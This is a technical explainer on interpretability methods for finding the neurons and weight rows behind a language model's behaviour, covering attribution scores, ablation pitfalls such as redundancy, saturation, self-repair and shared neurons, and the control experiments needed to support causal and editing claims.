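Suppose three neurons determine one output, such as the score of the first token of David Lewis's address. Each neuron contributes its activation times its output weight. The contributions are 0, 4 and −3, so the output is their sum, 1.

| Neuron | Activation | Output weight | Contribution | Change in output when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
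| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| C | 1 | −3 | −3 | +3 |

A ranking by activation puts A first, although zeroing A doesn't change the output. Multiplying each activation by its output weight corrects this. But if the ranking then ignores the sign, B and C look almost equally important, at 4 and 3. If an editor zeroes both to weaken the behaviour, the output falls from 1 to 0. Zeroing only B would have lowered it to −3, because C contributes −3.

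The same gap appears in real networks. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured the signed contributions of hidden units in ResNet-50, an image classifier in which these units can only have positive or zero activations. Some highly active units lowered the score of the class the network chose. Contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels (groups of units that detect the same feature) than activations were. Fewer channels had to be ablated to eliminate recognition of a class when they were chosen by contribution rather than by activation.

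The sign of a neuron's contribution applies only to the measured output, so a neuron that lowers the score of the address may raise the score of a refusal. Activation times output weight also measures only the direct effect on the output, so it misses any effect a neuron like A may have through later layers. Gradients include these indirect effects but have other problems.

### Redundant neurons

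Suppose a network's output is the smaller of 1 and a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either activation doesn't affect the output, and both gradients are 0. Zeroing one neuron lowers the sum to 1, which still gives an output of 1. Zeroing both reduces the output to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to show that gradients and single ablations can both fail in the same case.

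Integrated gradients along the joint path do better. As both activations grow from 0 to 1 together, the output rises until each reaches 0.5, then stays flat. The slope for each neuron is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so each neuron scores 0.5. However, two neurons that are both needed can also score 0.5 each.

An experimenter can distinguish the cases by starting with both neurons at zero and restoring one, instead of starting with both active and zeroing one.

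| How the output depends on the neurons | Zero one | Restore one from zero | Zero both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: a₁ × a₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Either enough: smaller of 1 and a₁ + a₂ | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Added: a₁ + a₂ | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, called these cases AND, OR and ADDER gates and looked for them in GPT-2 small, using tasks such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They searched for important connections between components in two ways, first replacing normal activations with ones from an altered prompt, then restoring normal activations while the model ran on the altered prompt. Connections found only by restoring counted as OR. Removing one OR connection into a component had little effect on the output, as expected for an OR gate, whereas removing one AND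 connection did about as much damage as removing two. The OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, so they seem to be backups for one another.

Combining the two directions found more of what the model relied on. When Chen and colleagues deleted the combined set, the model did worse on the task than when they deleted an equally large set from the usual search. But the combined set performed the task no better on its own than the usual set did. The labels are also unreliable when one direction returns many more connections than the other, because some ADDER connections then end up in the wrong group.

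Ablating neurons jointly is the most direct remedy, but there are soon too many combinations to test. The 36,864 feed-forward neurons of BERT-base make about 680 million pairs and over 8 trillion triples. If three neurons are each sufficient for the behaviour, testing every pair would still miss them. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, suggests greedy search as a compromise, together with more varied prompts. Varied prompts can distinguish neurons that look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, such as a neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms, which may both promote country names.

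Mueller also cautions that nobody had yet shown exact redundancy of this kind in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, and each has a measurable effect, though it can be tiny. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with built-in logical operations, in which one unit distinguished grammatical words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of information. Many units contributed to a direction in the layer's output that encoded the same distinction. Removing that direction raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size.

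Removing a shared direction edits every unit that carries it, without a search through combinations of units. But the editor has to know the direction first, and the edit changes every value vector with a component along it. Using this method means giving up the idea that a small set of neurons is responsible for the behaviour.

### Gradients that vanish when the model is confident

Well-learned content can look unimportant to a gradient score. Let z be the logit of the correct token, meaning its score before the model converts scores to probabilities, and let p be the resulting probability. With the other logits fixed, p = e^z / (e^z + C), where C is the sum of the other exponentials. The training loss is L = −log p, so

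∂L/∂z = −(1 − p)

When the model's probability p for the target token rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the loss gradient on that token's logit shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 in size, a factor of 50. The gradients on the other logits add up to 1 − p, so they shrink too. Since every weight affects the loss through the logits, the same factor scales the loss gradient of every weight in the model. A squared gradient, as in Fisher information, shrinks by a factor of 2,500.

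On a single token, every weight's loss gradient is multiplied by the same factor, one minus the token's probability, so the factor cannot change the order of the weights. It can change the order when an editor combines gradients across tokens or examples. Suppose the model gives one fact a probability of 0.99 and another 0.5. One weight matters only for the well-known fact, and changes its logit, relative to the alternatives, at a rate of 10. Another weight matters only for the less certain fact, at a rate of 1. Their loss gradients are 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the weight with a tenth of the influence scores five times as high. The same can happen within David Lewis's address, because once the model has produced most of it, ".com" is nearly certain and contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

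Scoring a difference of logits, for example between the right token and a plausible wrong one, removes this factor. MemFlex avoids most of it by computing the loss on random answers, to which the model gives a low probability. Neither change helps if the flat region lies inside the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient from x = 0 to x = 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the distance, 2, to recover the full change of 1.

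Attention weights often saturate in this way. When an attention head places nearly all its weight on one token, small changes in its inputs barely move that weight, but a large change could shift it to another token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching missed many important attention inputs in the model Pythia-12B. They fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all attention inputs together takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

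Path integration does not help when the function is flat along the whole path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) discusses the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), which stays at zero until the inputs add up to more than 2. If both inputs are 0.9, the gradient is 0 everywhere on the path from zero, so the integrated score is also 0. This score correctly predicts the effect of ablation, since setting the inputs to zero doesn't change the output. But it misleads someone who wants to strengthen the behaviour, because raising both inputs to 1.1 raises the output to 0.2.

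### Large edits and straight-line estimates

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but zeroing a neuron is often a large change. Suppose the output is a² and the activation a is 3, so the gradient is 6. Lowering the activation by 1% changes the output by −0.179, close to the first-order estimate of −0.18. Zeroing the neuron changes the output by −9, but the estimate is 6 × (−3) = −18, twice the true effect.

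The estimate leaves out the effect of curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For a change δ in the activation, the second-order correction is ½ × curvature × δ². Here it is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, which changes the estimate from −18 to −9. Some error remains if the output is not exactly quadratic.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared first-order estimates with real interventions on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On factual recall, it was between 42% and 69% in all five models tested. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, not from the curvature of the component's own activation function. The curvature from the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost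 uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting only for the local curvature made the estimates worse.

Adding the network's own curvature helped much more on some tasks than on others. On Llama-3.1-8B, splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one cut the error from 19.8% to 3.5% for sentences such as the one about Mary and John. For factual recall, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%, which is a problem for anyone who wants to locate facts. On the same kind of task, integrated gradients with ten steps still had an error of 64% in the small model Pythia-410M. With enough steps, the integral for a single component should match the true effect exactly, so either ten steps were too few or the two calculations differed in some other way.

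These corrections are also slower than gradient scores alone, because they need extra passes for each component. Zhang and Wang therefore correct only the components whose second-order term is large compared with the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, this rule flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with a relative error above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had such an error.

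A small error in the gradient can also make the estimated effect badly wrong when a component has opposing effects. Suppose a neuron raises the answer's score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results. This takes an extra backward pass for every layer.

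Kramár and colleagues also recommend testing the top-ranked components with real interventions. This test removes components whose scores were too high but cannot find those whose scores were too low, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much they missed. Such checks are worth repeating for each model because the accuracy of attribution patching can differ between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5.

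### Later layers that compensate

Even a real ablation can have a smaller effect than the component's contribution suggests, because later layers compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed factual statements. After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. This compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated. It made up for about 70% of the ablated layer's contribution, so the answer's score fell by only about 30% of that contribution.

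Part of the gap between a component's score and its causal effect can arise without a backup taking over. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to the output and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The early component's contribution is 1.0, but ablating it also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. One source was the normalisation step before the output, which divides the running state by a measure of its size, S. If an ablation shrinks the state, the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the state counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model with nothing after it except this step,

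change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and ablating it causes normalisation to scale up what remains by 2% (S/S′ = 1.02). The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The rescaling has offset more than half of the loss, even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Total compensation varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablating the head made the correct token more likely.

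Setting a component's output to zero can put the model in a state that no input would produce, and it can distort the normalisation more than other ablations do. Replacing the output with the component's output on another text reduces this problem. An experimenter can find genuine backup components by ablating the highest-scoring component, scoring the remaining ones again and repeating. Mueller notes that this works when one component normally prevents another from acting, because removing the first exposes the second. The result can depend on which component is ablated first.

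For an editor who plans to zero a component, the relevant effect is the drop in the answer's score after later layers compensate. If a component contributes 0.5 to the score but zeroing it lowers the score by only 0.2, it is a poor target on its own, and the edit may also need to include the backup components. Both studies focused on attention heads and whole layers, so they don't show how much later layers compensate when a few feed-forward neurons are zeroed.

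### Neurons shared among concepts

A saliency score can correctly estimate each neuron's effect on the target prompt and still rank the wrong neuron first. Suppose neuron D adds 3 to the score of the right address on the David Lewis prompt and on everybody else's prompts, while neuron E adds 2 on the David Lewis prompt and nothing on the others. Ranking by the effect on the David Lewis prompt alone puts D first, but zeroing D lowers the score of the right address on every prompt. Subtracting each neuron's average effect on the other prompts gives D a saliency score of 0 and E a score of 2, so E ranks first.

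The contrast protects only the text the editor included. If E also helps with French poetry, a comparison with other email addresses will not show it. A neuron like E may not even exist. In superposition, each neuron takes part in many concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons, so every candidate has substantial effects elsewhere.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by scoring features instead of neurons. A separately trained network again finds these features in Llama-3-8B's running state, and they hope each one stands for one thing. They look for Hindi features by comparing activations on prompts with the same meaning in Hindi and English. They then increase each feature slightly and measure whether probability moves from English to Hindi tokens. They multiply the two results and set negative values to zero, so a feature must both respond to Hindi and promote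 it to get a positive score.

This combines a contrast with a signed causal test, and it would reject all three misleading cases so far: a neuron with no effect, one that suppresses the behaviour and one that responds equally to everything. But the product does not measure the feature's effects on tasks outside the matched prompts. Changing a feature is also different from changing a neuron's weights, so an editor who translates the chosen features back into neurons has to deal with shared neurons again.

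### Scores at one position, edits at every position

Many scores are computed at one token position, often the last in the prompt, but a changed value vector acts at every position. In "Contact David Lewis at", a neuron might have an activation of 4 at "Lewis" and 0 at the final "at". Attention can carry the neuron's contribution from "Lewis" to the final "at", where the model predicts the address. A score computed only at that last token would be 0, yet zeroing the neuron could stop the model from predicting the address.

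*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured how attribution was distributed over positions in five models, on a task with repeated text. The position where the model made its prediction had 64% to 74% of the absolute attribution, so a score from that position alone would have left out 26% to 36%.

When a neuron's effects are summed over all token positions, effects of opposite sign cancel. If the effects are +2.0 at one token and −1.9 at another, they sum to 0.1, while their absolute values sum to 3.9. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats such cancellation as an error because it can hide a component that takes part in the computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, signed sums lost 7% to 13% of the total to cancellation.

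Whether this is an error depends on the edit. An experimenter who can ablate a neuron at one token should keep the positions separate. An editor who zeroes the neuron's value vector removes both effects, so 0.1 is the correct first-order estimate of the result on that prompt, and 3.9 would greatly overstate it. The edit also affects other prompts. If the neuron is active on 5% of tokens in ordinary text, the edit changes the model's state at 50,000 positions in every million tokens, and a score from the David Lewis prompt does not measure the effect at any of them. Scoring on general text estimates that damage, but only for the kinds of text in the sample.

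### Zeroing a neuron and rewriting it

A score that suits one kind of edit can be wrong for another. Zeroing neuron A, which has an activation of 10 and an output weight of 0, did not change the output. But if the editor can choose new output weights, A needs the smallest weight change of the three neurons to shift the output by a given amount. The output changes by the activation times the change in the weight, so lowering it by 1 takes a change of −0.1 in A's weight, −0.5 in B's or −1 in C's.

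A's activation is therefore a poor guide to what zeroing will do, but in this example it equals the gradient of the output with respect to the output weight. This is one reason fine-tuning or a computed edit can change a fact by changing weights that the model did not use for it. The edit is selective only if A is much less active on other prompts. Comparing A's activation on target and retain prompts before the edit can test this, but training may also change the weights that determine A's activation, which would invalidate the comparison.

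## What would show that the chosen weights cause the behaviour?

Suppose an editor scores every neuron on the prompt "Contact David Lewis at" and zeroes the 20 with the highest scores, and the model stops giving the address. This shows only that the edit works on this prompt. The editor needs separate experiments to test whether zeroing 20 other neurons would also have worked, whether the model can still produce the address in another way, and whether it can still complete other people's addresses.

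| Criterion | Claim | Experiment | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Editing the chosen weights produces the intended change | Edit only those weights | The behaviour stays the same |
| Necessity | No edit can produce the change without those weights | Freeze them and edit the rest of the model | The behaviour changes anyway |
| Uniqueness | No other set of similar size works | Search for a second set | A different set works as well |
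| Specificity of the location | The same edit fails at control locations | Repeat the edit at random or matched locations | The controls work as well |
| Selectivity of the edit | Other behaviour stays intact | Test the edited model on similar content and general ability | Other behaviour changes too |

Even if randomly chosen sets of weights almost always fail, the chosen set may not be the only one that works. If one in a million sets of 20 neurons works, random controls will almost always fail, but the model still contains a vast number of working sets. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two sets of connections that each perform the task about Mary and John perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%.

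Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether the set of neurons that changes a model's answer is unique. One question was who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this case who the main character is. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer, perhaps because a smaller change is then enough to reverse its preference.

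### Two meanings of "necessary"

Some papers use "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe an edit, and others use them to describe the model's normal behaviour, so the same experiment can be called a test of either. Eswar and colleagues call rows sufficient if zeroing them makes the model refuse, because they are describing what the edit is enough to do. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, call neurons necessary if zeroing them changes the model's prediction, because they want to know what the prediction depends on. They call neurons sufficient if the prediction stays the same when they zero the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers.

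Shilov and colleagues give the example of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Zeroing all six changed the predictions by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. They then kept the six, along with four neurons that matter for a large share of all text, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers. The median change was only 0.053. The other 26 layers and all the attention blocks stayed intact, so the six neurons are sufficient only when those parts are present. The six are also largely redundant, since zeroing any one of them did almost no damage.

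### What editors need and what claims about mechanism need

An editor needs sufficiency, meaning that changing the chosen weights is enough to change the behaviour, and selectivity, meaning that the change leaves other behaviour intact. If editing other weights would work too, the editor has more options, although someone removing private data should still check whether the model can produce it in other ways. The editor should also test the specificity of the location, because if editing random neurons works equally well, there is no need to compute a saliency score.

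A claim about mechanism, such as "these neurons retrieve the address", requires evidence that the model's normal answer depends on those neurons and that comparable neurons don't have the same effect. Calling them *the* neurons for the address also requires evidence of uniqueness. Neither claim requires selectivity, because one mechanism can serve many behaviours. Eswar and colleagues claim sufficiency and specificity for their refusal masks, but not necessity or uniqueness.

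Weights that a model depends on can be bad ones to train. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) studied "super weights", single weights whose removal wrecks a model. Zeroing a few of them in OLMo-1B multiplied its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, by 3,663. Training only the 4,096 weights ranked highest as super weights lowered accuracy on four-choice questions from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights from the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%. All runs used the same learning rate, so smaller steps might have made the super weights trainable.

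### What each control rules out

Comparing the edit with a random mask of equal size tests whether any edit of that size would have the same effect. If zeroing 20 random neurons also stops the model from producing the address, the saliency scores contributed nothing. The comparison needs several random masks because their effects vary. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that a few random sets included neurons on which the whole model depends, and so had much larger effects than the rest.

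The number of random masks also limits how strong the conclusion can be. The probability that the chosen mask beats all N random masks by chance is 1/(N + 1), which is 0.25 for three masks and 0.05 for 19. Testing 16 chosen sets at once requires a stricter threshold for the strongest result, usually 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which takes about 320 masks. *Calibrated concept profiles* used 320 masks, and 8 of its 16 sets passed in the fully trained model.

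A layer-matched mask tests whether the score found the right neurons or only the right layers. Suppose the 20 chosen neurons are all in layer 2, while the random masks are spread over 32 layers. The chosen mask could have a larger effect only because zeroing any 20 neurons in layer 2 stops the model from producing the address. A layer-matched control zeroes 20 random neurons in layer 2. If the model still produces the address, the identity of the neurons matters. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) warns that this comparison is imprecise when the chosen units are mostly in the first layer, where the effects of random selections vary widely. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) adds two similar controls, one using random neurons from each type of weight matrix and the other using neurons with large weights.

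An edit can also stop the address by damaging the model so badly that it can't complete any address. Comparing the edit with a mask of equal size doesn't rule this out, because ablations of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing six attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B raised perplexity to 625, but removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average.

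A damage-matched control adjusts the size of the random mask until it raises the loss on ordinary text as much as the chosen mask does. Suppose zeroing the 20 chosen neurons raises that loss by 0.1, and it takes 300 random neurons to do the same. If zeroing those 300 also stops the model from producing the address, general damage is enough to explain the result. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends such a control because its main ablation greatly increased perplexity, which made it hard to tell why the model had become worse at predicting brain recordings.

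Even a mask that beats all these controls may not be specific to David Lewis. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing had removed a constant that all the answers depended on. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons reduced the lead by 24%, so an editor who zeroed them to remove one capital would have weakened the others too.

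Controls also can't correct an ablation that changes the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a correct ablation of attention heads with one that, because of an easily made coding mistake, applied the change at the wrong point in the layer. The two versions' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

### The paired deletion test

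The paired deletion test checks both ends of a ranking. One arm zeroes the lowest-ranked k% of units, and the other zeroes the highest-ranked k%, each starting from the unedited model. Eswar and colleagues apply it to rows and calculate

Gap = perplexity without the highest-ranked rows − perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows

If the ranking reflects importance, removing the lowest-ranked rows does little damage and removing the highest-ranked rows does a lot, so the gap in damage between them is large. A random ranking should give a gap near zero, and a negative gap means that removing the lowest-ranked rows does more damage than removing the highest-ranked ones.

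Removing the lowest-ranked units together can expose a mistake that single ablations miss. If two neurons can replace each other, removing either one alone has little effect, so a score based on single ablations ranks both near the bottom. When both are removed at once, the model can no longer produce the answer.

A large gap in perplexity shows only that the ranking separates rows the model needs for ordinary text from rows it doesn't. To test a ranking for David Lewis's address, an experimenter would instead measure the probability of the address in both arms.

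### Does the shock of ablation cancel out?

Zeroing many units can put a model into states that never occurred in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Removing pixels from images can have the same effect. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the original classifier had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar. On a small artificial task, even the worst possible ranking of inputs looked good when the model was not retrained.

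Retraining solves the problem for pixels but not for weights, because a model retrained without some of its weights could relearn the address using the others. The test would then no longer measure what the original weights did.

Eswar and colleagues reply that both arms of the paired test zero the same number of rows, so any general shock is the same in both and cancels in the subtraction. To check this, split the rise in loss from zeroing a set S into I(S), the part due to lost information, and U(S), the part due to unfamiliar states. The difference between the two arms is then

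[I(top) − I(bottom)] + [U(top) − U(bottom)]

The second bracket is zero only if both arms disturb the model equally. Zeroing the same number of units in each arm doesn't guarantee that. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that up to four numbers in LLaMA2-7B's running state are far larger than the rest, the largest about 10,000 times the typical size, and that they stay nearly constant from text to text. Setting them to zero in one layer made perplexity too large to compute, while zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. Setting these large activations to their averages left perplexity at 5.47, the same as before.

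The averages contain no information about the particular text, so nearly all the damage from zeroing came from disrupting the model's computation. A ranking by activation size would put these four first and produce an enormous gap, even though they carry almost no information about the text.

The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. Neither this constant nor zero depends on the input, so both remove the same information, and any extra damage from zeroing comes from the choice of value. For the median attention head or feed-forward block in GPT-2 small, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero.

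The extra damage also seems to have differed between components, since zeroing ranked them in a different order than the best constant did. Li and Janson compared both rankings with a third, which came from replacing each component's output with its value on the same sentence with other names. This third ranking correlated at 0.91 with the best constant's ranking but only 0.59 with zeroing's. Masks that cover thousands of rows may average out some of these differences, but a few extreme rows can still dominate the result.

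Subtracting perplexities adds another problem, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If the two arms have perplexities of 20 and 10, the gap is 10. Anything that adds 2 to both losses multiplies both perplexities by e², or about 7.4, so the gap grows to about 74. Subtracting the losses instead would cancel this shared increase exactly.

Eswar and colleagues also note that random rankings produce no positive gap. This shows that zeroing alone doesn't create one, but it doesn't rule out an effect of extreme rows, because a random ranking spreads them over both arms while a ranking by size collects them in one. They argue more convincingly that if an edited model refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones and writes fluently, the edit has done more than break it.

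Zeroing is the right test for an editor who plans to zero the weights, because the shock is part of what the edit does. Someone making a claim about mechanism should repeat both arms with averages instead of zeros. An average removes the information that varies across the chosen texts and keeps what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If the gap between the arms disappears, the top-ranked units mainly supplied a constant.

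### The best possible edit at each location

When researchers train the chosen weights instead of zeroing them, they need to use the same objective and compute at every location they compare. Otherwise, the chosen location may perform better only because it received a better edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch) shows how misleading an unequal comparison can be.

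The study began with an existing method for making Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then shifts each selected head's output along the direction that separates true from false. This worked much better than the same procedure at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), but the difference does not by itself show that the chosen heads were special, because the comparison put the random heads at a disadvantage. The same activations determined both the choice of heads and the edit, so a head with an inaccurate probe could also get a poor direction.

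Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each location. Let o be the combined output of all heads in a layer and W the matrix that writes it to the running state. The unedited layer adds Wo to the state, and the edited layer adds

Wo + (a · o) Wb

Training sets the vectors a and b, and b must be zero outside the selected heads. The edit has direction Wb, and the product a · o determines its strength for each input.

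For training, they used pairs of true and false answers to the same question. Let r be the increase in the true answer's log-probability minus the increase in the false answer's, both relative to the original model. The loss is the sum over pairs of

(r − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is a constant between 0.1 and 0.5. The edit therefore aims to raise r to a target between 1 and 5, not as far as possible. Strictly, training finds a very good edit, not one that is provably the best. The comparison also needed different learning rates for different numbers of heads, so treating locations equally means searching equally hard for good settings at each of them.

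Trained edits at the 16 heads selected by probes made the model about as truthful and informative as training all heads did. But trained edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the full edit, although probes on those 5 heads were not accurate. The probe-selected heads had only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

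The single-head result is a little weaker than it sounds, because the restriction applies to b but not to a. The edit writes through one head, but its strength can depend on all the heads in the layer. The experiment also covers only one model and one broad behaviour, and it may be easier to find places where an edit makes a model more truthful than places where an edit removes a single email address.

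A successful edit shows that changing those weights in that way is enough to change the behaviour. It is evidence that the location is special only if equally well-trained edits elsewhere do worse. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation score is higher, whether the edit needs that location, or whether another location would be better. If a control edit elsewhere fails, that result applies only to the type of edit tested. For example, random rows of weights that don't produce refusal when zeroed might still produce it when trained.

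### A protocol for measuring both demands

1. **Set up the test.** Keep the prompts that choose the mask separate from those that test it. Check that the unedited model shows the behaviour, and measure probabilities as well as accuracy. GPT-2 small already scores 0% on the arithmetic test in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, but the probability of the right answer can still fall.

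2. **Edit at several locations.** Compare the chosen mask with random, layer-matched and damage-matched masks, and with an edit that may change all weights. Use the same objective, data and number of tuning runs for each, and report the spread across random masks.

3. **Measure the change on the original prompt and on paraphrases.** For a new answer with probability p before the edit and p′ after it, Hase and colleagues use (p′ − p)/(1 − p), the share of the possible improvement. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.90 on the original prompt but only to 0.50 on a paraphrase, the scores are 0.90 and 0.49. For removal, the corresponding score is (p − p′)/p, where p is the probability of the unwanted answer.

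4. **Test related facts.** The edit should leave similar facts alone, such as other people's addresses. Hase and colleagues check whether the new answer spreads to similar subjects, using 1 − |p′ − p|/(0.5 + |p − 0.5|), where 1 means no change. This score would miss an edit that replaces Mary Jones's address with nonsense, because it follows only the probability of the new answer. The test should therefore also measure the probability of her correct address. If the edit rewrites a fact, the consequences of that fact should change with it.

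5. **Measure general ability.** Record the loss on ordinary text and the scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

6. **Compare the masks at equal damage.** Vary the strength of each edit and compare how much the target behaviour has changed when the masks have done the same harm to related facts and general ability.

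## Which scores find the weights behind refusal and other broad behaviours?

Eswar and colleagues compared seven ways of ranking rows, using the same edit and the same tests. Four use no gradients: random numbers, the average size of a row's weights, the row version of Wanda, and mean activation (the average size of the row's output). The other three are LRP, integrated gradients with 16 steps, and a consensus score that averages a row's ranks under those two. The team computed the scores on 128 short passages from Wikipedia, zeroed rows without retraining, and measured perplexity on other passages. They tested five models, from LLaMA-3.2-1B to Gemma-3-12B.

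### Zeroing 30% of the rows

The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any edit. The difference in loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the second perplexity to the first. The stability column shows how closely rankings from 8 passages match rankings from all 128, and a value of 1 means the order is identical.

| Score | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% | Perplexity without the highest-ranked 30% | Difference in loss | Stability |
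|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 | – |
| Weight size | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.7 | – |
| Wanda, by row | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 | 0.994 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 | 0.965 |
| Consensus | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 | 0.945 |

Mean activation fails badly at finding rows the model can do without. The resulting perplexity of 139,874 is worse than blind guessing, since giving each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability would yield a perplexity of about 128,000. Integrated gradients does far better, but a perplexity of 97.8 still reflects heavy damage. The average loss per token nearly doubles, from 2.36 to 4.58, and average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks falls from 67% to 38% (a wrecked model scores about 30%). On the benchmark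 that asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy drops from 77% to 6%. Even removing only 10% of rows by integrated gradients raises perplexity to 18.3 and lowers average accuracy to 58%.

Eswar and colleagues compare the scores by the gap in perplexity. On this measure, LRP ranks first by a wide margin, and the gap for mean activation is more than half that for integrated gradients. Both results come mostly from the huge perplexities of models that have already collapsed. When the scores are compared by the difference in loss, the consensus score ranks first and the three attribution scores are clearly separated from the rest.

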